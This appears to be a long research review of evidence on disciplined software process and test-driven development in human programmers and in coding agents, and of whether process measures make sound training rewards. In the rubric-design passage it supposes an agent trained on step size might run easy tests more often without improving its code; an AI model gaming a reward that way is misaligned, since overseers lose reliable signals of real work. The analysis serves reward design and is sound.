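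Within a single harness, the correlation between process and outcome scores almost disappears. It was 0.12 for Agent-Rigor and 0.05 for the baseline, and neither was statistically significant. A correlation of 0.12 means differences in process account for about 1.4% of the variation in outcomes. Madiraju and Madiraju suggest that discipline mainly prevents catastrophic failures across the whole system, and that differences in task difficulty hide its effect on individual attempts.

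That may be right, but it weakens the case for using the score as a reward. In reinforcement learning, a process score is useful only if it distinguishes better from worse attempts by the same agent at the same issue. The correlation within a harness is more relevant to this than the difference between harnesses, but it still mixes easy and hard tasks. Repeated attempts by the same agent at each task would show whether its more disciplined attempts succeed more often.

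### What the research on human processes measured

Madiraju and Madiraju start from the premise that decades of research, in traditions such as the Personal Software Process (PSP) and Capability Maturity Model Integration (CMMI), have established process as a strong predictor of software quality. For support they cite a 1989 book by Watts Humphrey and the CMMI guidelines. Both sources describe how to manage software work, but neither is a controlled test of whether the advice improves it. The book also predates the PSP, which Humphrey introduced six years later.

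CMMI rates a whole organisation on five levels of process maturity. Organisations at the higher levels may also have more money, more experienced staff or steadier customers, so a lower defect rate among them wouldn't prove that the process was responsible. It also wouldn't show which steps an individual programmer should follow when fixing a bug, and a reward for an agent has to specify those steps.

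The PSP is a closer comparison because it concerns individuals. Programmers take a course, about a day a week for 15 weeks, in which they learn to plan their work, record their time and defects, review their designs and use the records to improve. Humphrey published data showing that participants introduced fewer defects as the course went on. Prechelt, Unger and Gramberg (1997) independently reported measurable benefits from the PSP, along with difficulty keeping students motivated.

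However, progress during a course is weak evidence, because programmers may improve through practice alone and the exercises differ in difficulty. *A controlled experiment on the effects of PSP training* (Prechelt and Unger, 1999) therefore compared students who had just taken the course with students from other programming courses. All 55 participants wrote a program for the same unusual search and encoding problem, taking between 3 and 50 hours.

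| Measure | PSP group | Other group |
|---|---|---|
| Typical ratio of actual to estimated time | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Average reliability on ordinary inputs | 90.4% | 93.6% |
| Average reliability on difficult inputs | 83.2% | 47.8% |
| Average productivity (programs per hour) | 0.098 | 0.140 |

The PSP group estimated their time better and wrote programs that handled unexpected but valid inputs far better. The two groups' programs did not differ significantly on ordinary inputs, and the PSP group's average productivity was about 30% lower. The PSP group's results also varied less on many measures, which Prechelt and Unger consider an important benefit because it makes a team's work more predictable. RigorBench found no such effect in agents, whose outcome scores had a standard deviation of 0.05 with both Agent-Rigor and the baseline.

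The difference between ordinary and difficult inputs gives some support for rewarding careful work. If the experiment had used only ordinary inputs, it would have missed the main improvement in quality, and hidden tests could miss a similar benefit in an agent. But the PSP combines many habits, so we can't tell from the result which of them helped. The students also weren't randomly assigned to the two groups, and those who chose the PSP course may have been different from the start.

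One result suggests that a process measure can also distract people from quality. The PSP students tended to submit their programs for a first acceptance test close to the time they had predicted they would finish. Prechelt and Unger suspect that the students felt pressure to meet their own estimates, and point out that they should have submitted when their programs were reliable.

Prechelt and Unger believed in the PSP both before and after the experiment, but found the results disappointing. When Humphrey heard about the results, he suggested that they look at their teaching methods. They replied that their PSP courses had ranked first in their department's student evaluations, and that their students' progress during the course resembled what Humphrey had published. Low use of the PSP could also explain the results, since they estimated that only about a third of students would regularly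 use its techniques after the course. The experiment therefore measured the effect of having learned a disciplined process, which may be much smaller than the effect of following one.

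## Test-driven development among human programmers: what the experiments found

Researchers have compared test-driven development (TDD) with other ways of working since the early 2000s. Company teams that adopted TDD had far fewer defects than similar teams that had not. However, in the controlled experiments that looked most closely at the order of work, people who wrote tests first often wrote more tests, but their code was no more correct than that of people who wrote tests afterwards. Some evidence suggests that the benefits of TDD come from working in short, regular steps, which programmers can do whether they write tests before or after the code.

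### What TDD is supposed to do

Kent Beck, who created TDD, prescribed running all the tests twice in each cycle, first to see the new test fail and then to see every test pass. The usual advice is to finish each cycle within five to ten minutes, according to *A Dissection of the Test-Driven Development Process* (Fucci, Erdogmus and colleagues, 2016).

Advocates expect TDD to produce better software in less time. Romano, Fucci and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Assessment on Affective Reactions of Novice Developers*, list three reasons. Writing a test forces the programmer to divide a problem into simpler ones, the test gives an early check on the code, and the tests build up into a suite that catches errors introduced later. Beck also had a psychological reason, which Dieste, Tosun and colleagues (2024) describe in *The role of slicing in test-driven development*. Programmers facing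 a complex task hesitate and plan too much in advance, and writing a test gives them something concrete to do. Beck considered TDD more a design technique than a testing one. A programmer who writes the test first has to decide what a function is called and what it returns before writing it.

Most of these benefits don't require writing the test first. A programmer who tests a few lines of code right after writing them gets feedback almost as early and ends up with a similar test suite. The effect on design depends more on the order, because a programmer who writes the code first has made many of the design decisions before writing the test.

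### Fewer defects at Microsoft and IBM

The most widely cited evidence for TDD comes from three teams at Microsoft and one at IBM. *Realizing quality improvement through test driven development* (Nagappan, Maximilien and colleagues, 2008) compared them with teams on similar projects that didn't use TDD. According to the figures Kelly reproduces in *Study on benefits of TDD*, the IBM team had about 40% fewer defects per line of code, and the Microsoft teams had about 60% to 90% fewer. The teams estimated that TDD added 15% to 35% to their development time.

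The teams in each pair were reasonably well matched. InfoQ's *TDD Improves Quality* (2009) reports that they worked on the same product, in the same programming languages and under the same senior manager. But the teams were not randomly assigned to TDD, and a team that adopts a demanding practice may already be more skilled or careful.

The comparisons also can't show which part of TDD helped. In *Assessing Test-Driven Development at IBM*, Maximilien and Williams report about 50% fewer defects in a system built with TDD than in a similar system tested ad hoc. A team that switches from ad hoc testing to TDD tests more thoroughly as well as earlier, and more thorough testing alone could explain the improvement.

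### Experiments on the order of test and code

To isolate the effect of writing tests first, researchers need a comparison group that tests just as often. That group uses iterative test-last development, in which the programmer writes a small piece of code, tests it immediately and moves on to the next.

*On the effectiveness of the Test First Approach to Programming* (Erdogmus, Morisio and Torchiano, 2005) compared 11 undergraduates who wrote tests before code with 13 who wrote them after. Each student wrote a program that keeps score in a game of bowling. The test-last group's programs were slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant, as Santos, Vegas and colleagues (2020) recount in *Increasing Validity Through Replication*. The test-first students wrote more tests on average, and students who wrote more tests tended to be more productive. The minimum quality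 of the programs also rose with the number of tests in both groups. When Fucci and Turhan repeated the experiment with 58 students, the test-first group did slightly better, but again the difference was not significant.

Experiments this small can easily miss a real effect. In *A Family of Experiments on Test-Driven Development*, Santos, Vegas and colleagues (2020) therefore combined 12 of their own experiments, with 411 participants at four companies and eight universities. All the participants were new to TDD. Each wrote one or two small programs, usually the bowling scorer or a controller for a vehicle on a grid, and had two and a half hours for each. The researchers measured quality as the percentage of their tests that a program passed.

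On average, programs written with TDD scored about 7 percentage points lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 14.5 points lower to 0.3 points higher. This doesn't prove that TDD made the programs worse, but it makes a substantial benefit for beginners unlikely. The results differed widely between sites, from 29 points lower with TDD to 17 points higher.

An earlier group of experiments gave almost the same average. Santos, Järvinen and colleagues (2018), in *Does the performance of TDD hold across software companies and premises?*, tested 33 professionals at the security company F-Secure and the telecommunications company Bittium, but many participants barely got their programs working. At Bittium the average score was 2.5% with TDD and 15.5% with iterative test-last development. Scores this low may reflect how hard it is to apply an unfamiliar method in just over two hours more than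 how well the method works once people know it.

Baldassarre, Caivano and colleagues (2021) studied 30 computer science students in *Studying Test-driven Development and its Retainment Over a Six-month Time Span*. The students first wrote a program in whatever way they preferred, then learned TDD and used it to write another. About six months later, they did two more tasks, one with TDD and one in their preferred way. The researchers found no significant difference in quality or productivity between the two approaches, but the students' tests contained more checks when they used TDD (9.0 on average, against 6.4).

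The tests students wrote with TDD also caught more of the faults that the researchers had planted in the code, 40% against 32% without it. But the whole improvement came from the last session, in which the tests caught 48.5%. In the students' first session with TDD, the tests caught 32%, the same as in both sessions without it. TDD may take time to improve people's tests, or the students may simply have become better at testing.

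| Experiments | Participants | Comparison | Quality with TDD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdogmus and colleagues | 24 students | Iterative test-last | Slightly lower, not significant |
| Santos and colleagues, F-Secure and Bittium | 33 professionals | Iterative test-last | 7.0 points lower (from 14.5 lower to 0.5 higher) |
| Santos and colleagues, 12 experiments | 411 students and professionals | Iterative test-last | 7.1 points lower (from 14.5 lower to 0.3 higher) |
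| Baldassarre and colleagues | 30 students | Whatever the student preferred | 0.4 points lower, not significant |

These experiments are not fully independent. Natalia Juristo, a software engineering researcher in Madrid, is an author of the last three, and nearly all the experiments use the bowling program. A peculiarity of that task or of the training could therefore affect several results.

### What the reviews conclude

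Reviews of a wider range of studies are somewhat more favourable to TDD. The table is based on the summaries by Fucci's and Baldassarre's groups.

| Review | Studies | Quality | Productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turhan and colleagues (2010) | 32 | Moderate improvement, weaker in the most rigorous studies | Inconclusive |
| Rafique and Mišić (2013) | About 25 | Small improvement, larger in industry | Inconclusive, with a fall in industry |
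| Munir and colleagues (2014) | 41 | Improvement in the studies rated highest, inconclusive overall | Inconclusive overall |

Rafique and Mišić's result depends on what TDD is compared with. TDD improved quality relative to a waterfall approach, in which programmers write the whole program before testing it. In the academic experiments that compared TDD with iterative test-last development, quality was slightly lower with TDD. Productivity with TDD was slightly lower than with waterfall but slightly higher than with iterative test-last development.

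Munir and colleagues graded each study for rigour (good research and reporting practice) and relevance (realism). All nine studies with high grades for both found better quality with TDD. But these were case studies and surveys, which are less able than experiments to separate the effect of TDD from everything else about a team. The rigorous but less realistic studies were mostly experiments with students, and most of those found no difference.

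Other evidence from companies also suggests that TDD takes extra time. *Evaluating advantages of test driven development* reports an experiment in a Spanish software house in which TDD improved the programmers' tests but slowed their work.

### Why the results disagree

In *Why Research on Test-Driven Development is Inconclusive?*, Ghafari, Gross and colleagues (2020) attribute the inconclusive results to differences in how researchers define TDD, whom they recruit, what tasks and projects they choose, and what they compare TDD with.

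The measured effect of TDD on quality probably depends most on what TDD is compared with. Santos and colleagues catalogued 36 earlier studies, whose results range from 39% worse to 267% better with TDD. In 29 of them the alternative was a waterfall approach, and in only five was it iterative test-last development. A waterfall group may run out of time before testing anything, so comparing it with a TDD group gives little evidence about whether tests should come before or after the code.

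Recent papers on coding agents can make the evidence for TDD look stronger by citing only the favourable studies. *TDFlow* (2025) describes TDD as repeatedly shown to improve quality but take more time. It relies mainly on studies of the Microsoft and IBM teams and on an experiment by George and Williams, in which 24 professionals produced 18% better code with TDD but took 16% longer. The catalogue by Santos and colleagues lists the professional experiment with an 18% gain as another comparison with waterfall.

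Definitions of TDD also vary. Many researchers reduce it to writing tests first and pay little attention to the length of the cycles or to cleaning up the code, so two experiments on "TDD" may test different practices. Programmers who say they use TDD may also follow different practices. Ghafari and colleagues cite a study by Beller and colleagues that recorded the work of 2,443 developers over two and a half years and found a strict TDD pattern in only 2.2% of the sessions in which developers ran tests.

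Compliance is low even in experiments. When Baldassarre's students were supposed to be using TDD, only about a quarter of their cycles were test-first. Another 23% were clean-up, which is part of TDD but doesn't count as test-first, so compliance was somewhat higher than a quarter. Still, the students often didn't follow TDD, so the results may understate its effect, as with the Personal Software Process.

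Most participants also had little practice with TDD. Among the studies Ghafari and colleagues sorted by experience, only one had participants with more than a year of TDD experience. That study, *Causal Factors, Benefits and Challenges of Test-Driven Development* by Buchan, Li and MacDonell (2011), collected practitioners' opinions and did not measure their code. Beginners may also dislike TDD. In an experiment with 29 students, Romano and colleagues found that students who used TDD liked their way of working less than students who chose their own.

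Finally, the typical task is a short exercise in an empty project. Such an exercise reveals little about TDD's long-term benefits, because nobody has to change the program a year later with the help of its tests. It also leaves out most of a programmer's ordinary work. Ghafari and colleagues classified 12 of the studies they examined as work on new projects and only two as work on existing code, and noted that researchers have paid little attention to bug fixing. In one exception, a team at Nokia Siemens Networks that had used TDD for three years considered it unsuitable for fixing bugs, especially those that are hard to reproduce.

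### Separating order from step size

Programmers who follow TDD write tests first, but they also work in shorter steps and perhaps at a steadier pace. Fucci and colleagues tried to separate the effects of these habits by recording what 39 professionals did during programming workshops at two companies. The participants wrote the bowling and vehicle programs and extended an existing music application, with four or five hours for each task. The researchers had told them to work either test-first or test-last, but analyzed how each person actually worked, regardless of those instructions.

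A plug-in for the programming software recorded every edit and test run. The researchers divided each recording into cycles, each ending when all the tests passed. They calculated four measures for each of 82 completed tasks. Quality was the average share of the researchers' checks that passed, counting only the parts of the task that the participant had attempted with some success.

| Measure | How it was calculated | Median | Correlation with quality |
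|---|---|---|---|
| Step size | Median length of a cycle | 4.4 minutes | −0.27 |
| Regularity | Typical difference from that length | 4.5 minutes | −0.36 |
| Order | Share of cycles that were test-first | 33% | 0.12 |
| Refactoring | Share of cycles spent reorganising code | 23% | −0.11 |

Only the first two correlations were statistically significant. They are negative because shorter and more even cycles went with better code. The researchers next put all four measures into a statistical model and removed those that added too little to its predictions. Order dropped out, which left:

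*quality = 77.7 − 0.34 × step size − 0.43 × irregularity − 0.25 × refactoring share*

Suppose two programmers each spend 20% of their cycles on refactoring. One works in five-minute cycles that typically vary by two minutes, so the model predicts a quality of 77.7 − 1.7 − 0.9 − 5.0, or about 70. The other works in 30-minute cycles that typically vary by 15 minutes, and the predicted quality is about 56. Writing the tests first or last doesn't change either prediction. Shortening cycles that are already short makes little difference, since going from ten minutes to five adds only 1.7 points.

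The productivity model also dropped order and kept the same three measures. More refactoring was associated with lower quality and lower productivity, which is surprising because refactoring is meant to improve code. Fucci and colleagues suspect that programmers often added untested features while refactoring, and that the plug-in couldn't distinguish the two activities.

### How far to trust the result

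Fucci and colleagues conclude that programmers can test in whichever order they prefer, provided they keep writing tests and take small, regular steps. Their data give this advice limited support, because the model explains only 12% of the variation in quality and the estimate for regularity isn't statistically significant. Step size and regularity are also correlated, so the study can't show which matters more.

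Nobody assigned the participants to short or long cycles, so skill could explain the association. Better programmers may both work in smaller steps and write better code. Long cycles may also be a result of poor code, and not only a cause of it, because a cycle ends only when all the tests pass. A programmer who introduces a fault and spends half an hour looking for it therefore produces a long cycle.

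The evidence that order doesn't matter has gaps too. In three-quarters of the recordings, fewer than half the cycles were test-first, so the study provides little evidence about people who follow TDD consistently. Order was also confounded with difficulty, because the researchers assigned the hardest task, the music application, only as a TDD exercise. The harder work could have hidden a benefit from testing first.

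Other experiments make up for some of these weaknesses. Fucci and colleagues describe two by Pančur and Ciglarič, who kept the step size similar in a test-first and a test-last group and found no evidence that the order affected quality or productivity. The experiments by Erdogmus's and Santos's groups suggest the same, since both compared TDD with a method designed to use equally small steps.

Dieste and colleagues tested step size more directly in a 2015 experiment with 20 programmers at Ericsson, published in 2024. Some participants received an ordinary description of the program, and others received one that the researchers had divided into small steps, each with an example to use as a test. When the programmers used TDD, the divided description raised the average score from 46% to 72% on the bowling task and from 11% to 53% on the vehicle task. In an earlier session, when they used test-last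 development, the divided description made almost no difference overall.

The researchers assigned the descriptions at random, so this is better evidence of cause and effect than the correlations. Dieste and colleagues take this to mean that small steps are central to TDD in particular. But they doubt that the programmers followed the test-last method in the first session, when the programmers had little experience with the testing tool. By the second session the programmers had received more training, which may have taught them to use the small steps. Each group also had only four to six people, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

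### The case for writing tests first anyway

Defenders of TDD can object that the experiments test beginners. Santos and colleagues themselves suggest that the benefits may appear only after months of practice, and want experiments that compare experts in TDD with experts in other methods. The six-month study doesn't answer this objection, because the students' courses didn't use TDD between the two rounds, so it tested only whether they remembered the method.

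A month-long study by Latorre, which Baldassarre and colleagues summarise, is more informative about learning. After a short introduction to TDD, 30 professionals followed its cycle between 80% and 90% of the time, and all of them delivered working software. Only the most experienced were as productive as with their usual method. So people can quickly learn to follow the steps, but may take longer to regain their speed.

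Test-driven development may also have long-term benefits that a three-hour exercise can't reveal. Sanchez, Williams and Maximilien report in *A Longitudinal Study of the Use of a Test-Driven Development Practice* that an IBM team sustained its quality improvement over five years and ten releases, and built a large collection of automated tests. However, the team wrote its tests "before or while" it wrote the code, so the study supports continuous testing more than it supports always writing tests first. A large test suite also takes work to maintain. Ghafari and colleagues cite a financial product whose tests grew much faster than its code over eight years, so the developers had to keep cleaning them up.

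Perhaps the best argument for TDD is that writing tests first makes sure they get written. *A Longitudinal Cohort Study on the Retainment of Test-Driven Development* (Fucci, Romano and colleagues, 2018), an earlier report on the six-month study, recommends TDD to companies because people who use it write more tests, which help to find faults later. The extra tests didn't make the students' programs more correct at the time, but requiring the test first makes it harder for a programmer under pressure to skip writing it.

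### What a rubric that checks the order would reward

A rubric based only on whether the test came before the code would reward the part of TDD with the weakest experimental support. For example, an agent that wrote 20 tests at once, then 400 lines of code, and then spent a long time getting the tests to pass would earn full marks, although it had completed only one large cycle. An agent that repeatedly wrote ten lines and then tested them would earn nothing, although its way of working is closer to the one Fucci and colleagues associated with better code.

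A designer could instead measure step size from the trajectory, for example by counting the lines changed between consecutive successful test runs. But the human studies don't provide a target, because five to ten minutes is advice for people and nobody has established an equivalent number of lines or actions for an agent. Long cycles may also be partly a symptom of difficulty, so rewarding short ones could teach the agent to run easy tests more often without improving its code.

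A designer who wants more and better tests can reward them directly by counting how many planted faults they catch. It would then hardly matter whether the agent writes its tests before or after the code, since it can still run a test written afterward on the old code to see it fail.

These measures may not matter much for the repairs that developers usually train agents on. A programmer can repair `kernS` and test the result in a single cycle, so there is no series of steps to make smaller or more regular. The human experiments mostly concern small new programs and provide little evidence about whether writing tests first helps someone fix a fault in a large existing program.

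## Telling agents to test first, test last or not at all: two experiments

The experiments on people found little benefit from writing tests before code, but few of them involved repairing existing software. Two research groups have since run experiments on agents that fix bugs. At Google, whether the test or the fix came first made no measurable difference to the share of good repairs. Tests still helped to identify good fixes, provided they failed before the fix and passed after it. In a study led from Singapore Management University, two models solved slightly fewer issues when their instructions discouraged new test files, but the difference could be due to chance, and the models processed far less text.

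### Three sets of instructions at Google

Google's repair agent, Passerine, works on bugs in the company's own code and sends its patches to human developers for review. In *Dynamic Cogeneration of Bug Reproduction Test in Agentic Program Repair*, Cheng, Tufano and colleagues (2026) ran it on 120 bugs that people had reported inside the company. Developers had already fixed every bug and written a test for it, which the agent never saw. More than half the bugs were in C++ or Java, whereas SWE-bench Verified covers only Python projects.

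Cheng and colleagues asked agents for a fix and a reproduction test in the same patch, but varied the instructions about order. The test-first agent had to write the test, run it to confirm that it reproduced the bug, fix the bug and run the test again. The test-last agent had to write the fix first, then add a test and run it to check the fix. A third agent could work in any order. Each agent used the model Gemini 2.5 Pro and made 20 attempts at every bug, with up to 25 steps per attempt. For comparison, a fourth agent was told to write only a fix, and a fifth only a test.

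Cheng and colleagues varied more than the order of testing, because they told only the test-first agent to run its test on the faulty code. A test-last agent could follow its instructions and still submit a test that passes with or without the fix. If testing first had produced better repairs, this extra check could have been the reason.

### The same share of good fixes

In the table, a good fix is one that passes the developer's hidden test.

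| | Any order | Test first | Test last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that edited a test file | 44% | 56% | 54% |
| Attempts that edited a test file first | 25% | 79% | 4% |
| Patches with a good fix | 18% | 17% | 18% |
| Bugs that only this agent fixed | 6 | 2 | 1 |

The agents mostly followed the prescribed order, although the figures for order exclude attempts that edited no files. They were less reliable about writing a test at all, and 44% of the test-first attempts never created or edited a test file. The agent that could choose the order usually began with the fix, as most human developers do.

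In 20 attempts at each bug, the agent with no prescribed order fixed the most bugs at least once, including six that neither of the others fixed. This is weak evidence that leaving the order open helps. Cheng and colleagues found eight bugs that this agent fixed and the agent that wrote only fixes did not, but it fixed seven of them only once in 20 attempts each. They think randomness could explain the difference.

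A rough calculation shows how easily this can happen. Suppose a bug is so hard that each attempt has a 5% chance of fixing it, whatever the instructions. An agent that tries 20 times then has about a 64% chance of fixing it at least once (1 − 0.95²⁰). The chance that exactly one of three agents fixes it is about 25% (3 × 0.64 × 0.36²). With 36 such bugs, about nine would appear to need one particular way of working, which is the number in the table. A split of those nine at least as uneven as 6, 2 and 1 would also occur fairly often by chance. The share of good fixes is a steadier measure because it draws on 2,400 attempts per agent, and it was almost identical for all three.

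Writing the test first made the attempts longer because the agent had to run the test and sort out unexpected errors in it before starting on the repair. With a limit of 25 steps, this may have prevented the test-first agent from fixing some bugs, so a higher limit could narrow or reverse the one-point difference. Asking for a test did not appear to reduce the number of bugs fixed, since the agents that wrote both tests and fixes repaired about as many bugs as the agent that wrote only fixes, or more.

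### When a test indicates a good fix

Cheng and colleagues also looked at whether a patch with a test was more likely to contain a good fix, and found that it depended on what the test did when they ran it.

| Patches counted | Any order | Test first | Test last |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patches | 18% | 17% | 18% |
| Patches without a test | 14% | 19% | 11% |
| Patches with any test | 24% | 16% | 24% |
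| Test fails on the old code and passes with the agent's fix | 44% | 48% | 43% |
| Test fails on the old code and passes with the developer's fix | 77% | 70% | 82% |

The presence of a test is a poor guide to the quality of a patch. Patches with a test were somewhat better than those without for two of the agents, but slightly worse for the test-first agent. A test in a patch for `kernS` could fail because of a misspelled import, or call a different function and always pass, and in either case it would provide no evidence about the repair.

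A test that fails on the old code and passes on the new code more than doubles the chance of a good fix, because the patch must have changed some behaviour the test checks. The chance is still below one half, because the test may check too little, or the agent may have misunderstood the issue and written both the fix and the test to match. The check in the last row of the table avoids much of this problem, but it requires the developer's fix, which nobody has when the agent is working on a new bug.

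Easy bugs could explain part of the pattern, although the signal remained useful when Cheng and colleagues compared patches for the same bug. Even then, an agent that happened to understand the bug on one attempt would be more likely to produce both a good test and a good fix. The result justifies using such tests to choose between patches, but it doesn't show that writing them improved the fixes.

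*Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (Mohsin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence that the check itself is useful. Its search procedure for SWE-bench Verified runs the agent's reproduction test on the patched project, then removes the patch and runs the test again. If the test passes both times, the patch scores zero and the agent looks elsewhere in the code. The procedure resolved 52.8% of the issues. Without the comparison between the two versions, the rate fell to 47.4%, close to the 46.8% from making eight ordinary attempts and selecting one. Because the procedure recreates the faulty code by removing the patch, it can confirm that a test fails on that code even if the agent didn't write the test first.

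There is still an argument for writing the test first. *On the risk of coding before testing* (2026) points out that a model testing its own finished code may base the tests on what the code does, including its mistakes. Google's figures partly support this. Of the tests that failed before the agent's fix and passed after it, 53% were also correct when judged against the developer's fix if the agent had written the test first, compared with 44% if it had written the test last. But when the agent's fix was good, the test-last agent supplied a correct test with it 54% of the time, and the test-first agent only 33%. Having a finished fix seems to help the agent write a test if the fix is right, but to mislead it if the fix is wrong.

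### Why reviewers still want tests

Code owners, the developers responsible for particular parts of Google's code, review Passerine's patches. In discussions and review comments, they strongly preferred patches that include a reproduction test. A test makes them more confident in the fix and helps the patch meet the company's coding standards. It also stays in the project and can catch the same bug if it returns. Human developers don't always supply one. Of Google's human-written patches for one common kind of crash in 2024, 39% changed the tests.

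A simple way to satisfy the code owners would be to reject every patch without a test. Cheng and colleagues tried this with the attempts that had no prescribed order. Their system selects at most one patch per bug. Among bugs with at least one good fix among the candidates, the usual selection method chose a good fix for 81%. Rejecting patches without tests reduced this to 54%. Of the patches selected under this rule, 32% contained a good fix, only slightly more than the 30% before.

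A softer preference for patches with tests worked better. The usual method groups identical patches and picks one from the largest group, which disadvantages patches with tests because agents write tests in many different ways. Cheng and colleagues grouped patches by the fix alone, then preferred one with a test within the largest group. This found a good fix for 76% of the fixable bugs and raised the share of selected patches with both a good fix and a correct test from 8% to 16%.

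In a sample of failed attempts, the most common failure was a patch with no test. Usually the agent had written a test and then deleted it, which is easy to correct. In 77% of these deletions, the agent had treated the test as a temporary aid, and in the rest it couldn't get the test working. A reward based only on the final patch would give no credit for this testing, while one based on the trajectory would give credit for a test that the code owner never receives.

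### Models that write many tests and one that writes almost none

The other experiment examined whether agents need to write test files at all, without changing the order of work. In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) analysed 5,000 attempts at the issues in SWE-bench Verified. The first 3,000 came from public records of six models working with mini-SWE-agent, a simple harness that lets the model run commands. Its standard instructions recommend testing unusual cases but let the model decide how.

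| Model | Issues on which it wrote a test file | Resolve rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.6% | 74.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.0% | 74.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.4% | 71.8% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.6% | 63.4% |
| MiniMax M2 | 98.6% | 61.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 88.4% | 60.0% |

GPT-5.2 wrote test files on only 12 of the 500 issues and solved nearly as many as the best models, while the three models that wrote test files most often solved the fewest. The models differ in many other ways, and a weaker model may need to check more of its work, so this comparison doesn't show that tests do harm. Within each model, the difference in test writing between solved and unsolved issues is smaller. Kimi K2 Thinking, for example, wrote test files on 97.5% of the issues it solved and 97.8% of those it didn't.

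Agents also ran their new tests more often on issues they failed to solve, an average of 6.5 times compared with 4.8 on issues they solved. A likely explanation is that the unsolved issues were harder, since an agent that is stuck has more reason to keep testing. A reward based on the number of test runs could therefore favour attempts that are going badly.

The comparison counts only Python files with conventional test names. GPT-5.2 could also have run the project's existing tests or checked its work with a short command in the terminal, and neither would count. The 2.4% therefore measures how often GPT-5.2 created test files, and the model may have tested its repairs much more often.

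Many of the files would also make poor permanent tests. Across the other five models, statements that print a value outnumber assertions, which check a condition automatically, by about five to one. In the `kernS` example, an agent might print the expression that the function returns and read it, without asserting that it is correct. This can help the agent understand the program, but a later developer who runs the file would get no warning if the bug came back.

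### Telling agents to start or stop writing tests

Chen and colleagues then changed the instructions for four of the models and reran each on all 500 issues. They told GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro to write at least one new test file. They told Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner not to write any new test files or scripts, and removed the standard advice about testing unusual cases. The table compares the results with each model's original attempts. Input tokens are the pieces of text the model reads. They account for much of the cost of running an agent.

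| Model | New instruction | Issues resolved | 95% interval for the change | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 359 → 359 | −14 to +14 issues | +9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 371 → 366 | −17 to +7 issues | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write no tests | 317 → 304 | −32 to +6 issues | −49.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write no tests | 300 → 291 | −29 to +11 issues | −32.9% |

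None of the changes in resolved issues was statistically significant. The changes in token use were significant for every model except Gemini 3 Pro, which had often written test files already. The instructions made Gemini start writing them on only 36.8% of the issues, compared with 93.2% for GPT-5.2. Kimi stopped writing them on 68.0% of the issues and DeepSeek on 74.6%.

With the new instructions, GPT-5.2 solved 27 issues that it had failed before and failed 27 that it had solved, so its total did not change. The tests may have caused some of these changes by helping the agent on some issues and misleading it on others. However, Chen and colleagues ran each version only once, and an agent can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next even with the same instructions.

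The results don't rule out that Kimi and DeepSeek do worse without new tests. Both agents' repair totals fell, and Kimi's interval extends to 32 fewer repairs, or 6.4 percentage points, which is larger than any gain from a process reward in the ByteDance and Microsoft experiments. Chen and colleagues therefore say they haven't established that the agents are equally effective without new tests.

The losses were concentrated on issues where the agents followed the instruction and stopped writing test files. On those issues, DeepSeek lost 49 repairs and gained 28, and Kimi lost 42 and gained 31. These figures may overstate the harm, at least for DeepSeek. Its original attempts without a test file had mostly failed, so selecting issues where it had written one also favours successful attempts. DeepSeek would probably solve fewer of those issues on a second run even with the old instructions.

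The comparison is also less reliable because the original attempts by three of the models used older releases of mini-SWE-agent, and some of the new runs accessed the model through a different service. Agents in every condition could still run existing tests and make quick checks in the terminal, so the experiment shows what happens when agents write fewer test files, which is a smaller change than giving up testing.

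The benchmark also doesn't account for the main reason Google's code owners gave for wanting tests. It gives no credit for a good new test, even one that would make the patch easier to review or catch a fault a year later. If a designer wants agents to leave useful tests behind, an unchanged resolve rate is not an argument against rewarding those tests. It does mean the designer needs to show that the tests are useful, and files full of print statements probably aren't.

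### TDD instructions and damage to existing code

Test-driven development should also help programmers avoid breaking working code. In *TDAD*, Alonso, Yovine and Braberman (2026) tested whether it does this for agents. They ran a compressed version of the 30-billion-parameter model Qwen3-Coder on 100 issues from SWE-bench Verified with three sets of instructions. The first was a default prompt, the second added a TDD procedure, and the third combined TDD with a map of which existing tests were related to each source file, so that the agent could run those tests before submitting.

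| Instructions | Resolve rate | Existing tests broken | Patches that broke at least one test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 31% | 6.1% | 30.2% |
| TDD | 31% | 9.9% | 33.3% |
| TDD and test map | 29% | 1.8% | 33.3% |

Alonso and colleagues conclude that telling an agent how to do TDD is counterproductive unless it is also told which tests to check. They suggest that the long procedure took up space the small model needed for the project's code and encouraged more ambitious changes. Their figures for broken tests differ greatly across the three sets of instructions, but about a third of the patches broke something under each set.

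The large differences come from a few patches. With the TDD instructions, the agent broke 799 existing tests, 237 more than with the default prompt. Two Django issues are enough to account for the whole increase. With the TDD instructions, the agent submitted patches for them that broke all 251 of the tests that were supposed to keep passing. With the default prompt, it submitted no patch for either issue, so it couldn't break any of those tests.

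Alonso and colleagues list five issues with especially severe damage, including these two. Without the five, the share of broken tests would be about 1.8% with the default prompt, 1.6% with TDD and 1.7% with TDD and the map. The overall averages are therefore a poor guide to the other 95 issues. Still, excluding the worst cases after seeing the results isn't a fair test of safety, because a patch that breaks hundreds of tests is a serious failure. The agent with the map submitted no patch for four of the five issues, so part of its advantage came from producing fewer patches. Alonso and colleagues ran no significance tests and acknowledge that larger models may behave differently.

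Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) interpret the results similarly in their survey of the field, *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models*. They accept that the share of broken tests fell, but point out that repairs did not increase and the share of damaging patches did not fall. They also warn that telling an agent to use TDD doesn't prove that it did so, or that TDD helped if it did. In another study they describe, instruction files led agents to run more tests without resolving more issues.

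### Instructions that supply a missing step

*SWE-Skills-Bench* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests TDD instructions on a wider range of work. The researchers collected 98 public "skills", which are written guides that an agent can load for a particular kind of task. They designed ten tasks around each skill's advice and ran every task with and without the skill, using four combinations of model and harness. A skill for TDD changed the average share of checks passed by +0.3, −1.8, +13.0 and −3.4 percentage points in the four combinations. The overall gain of 2.1 points was not statistically significant, and neither were the effects of 91 other skills.

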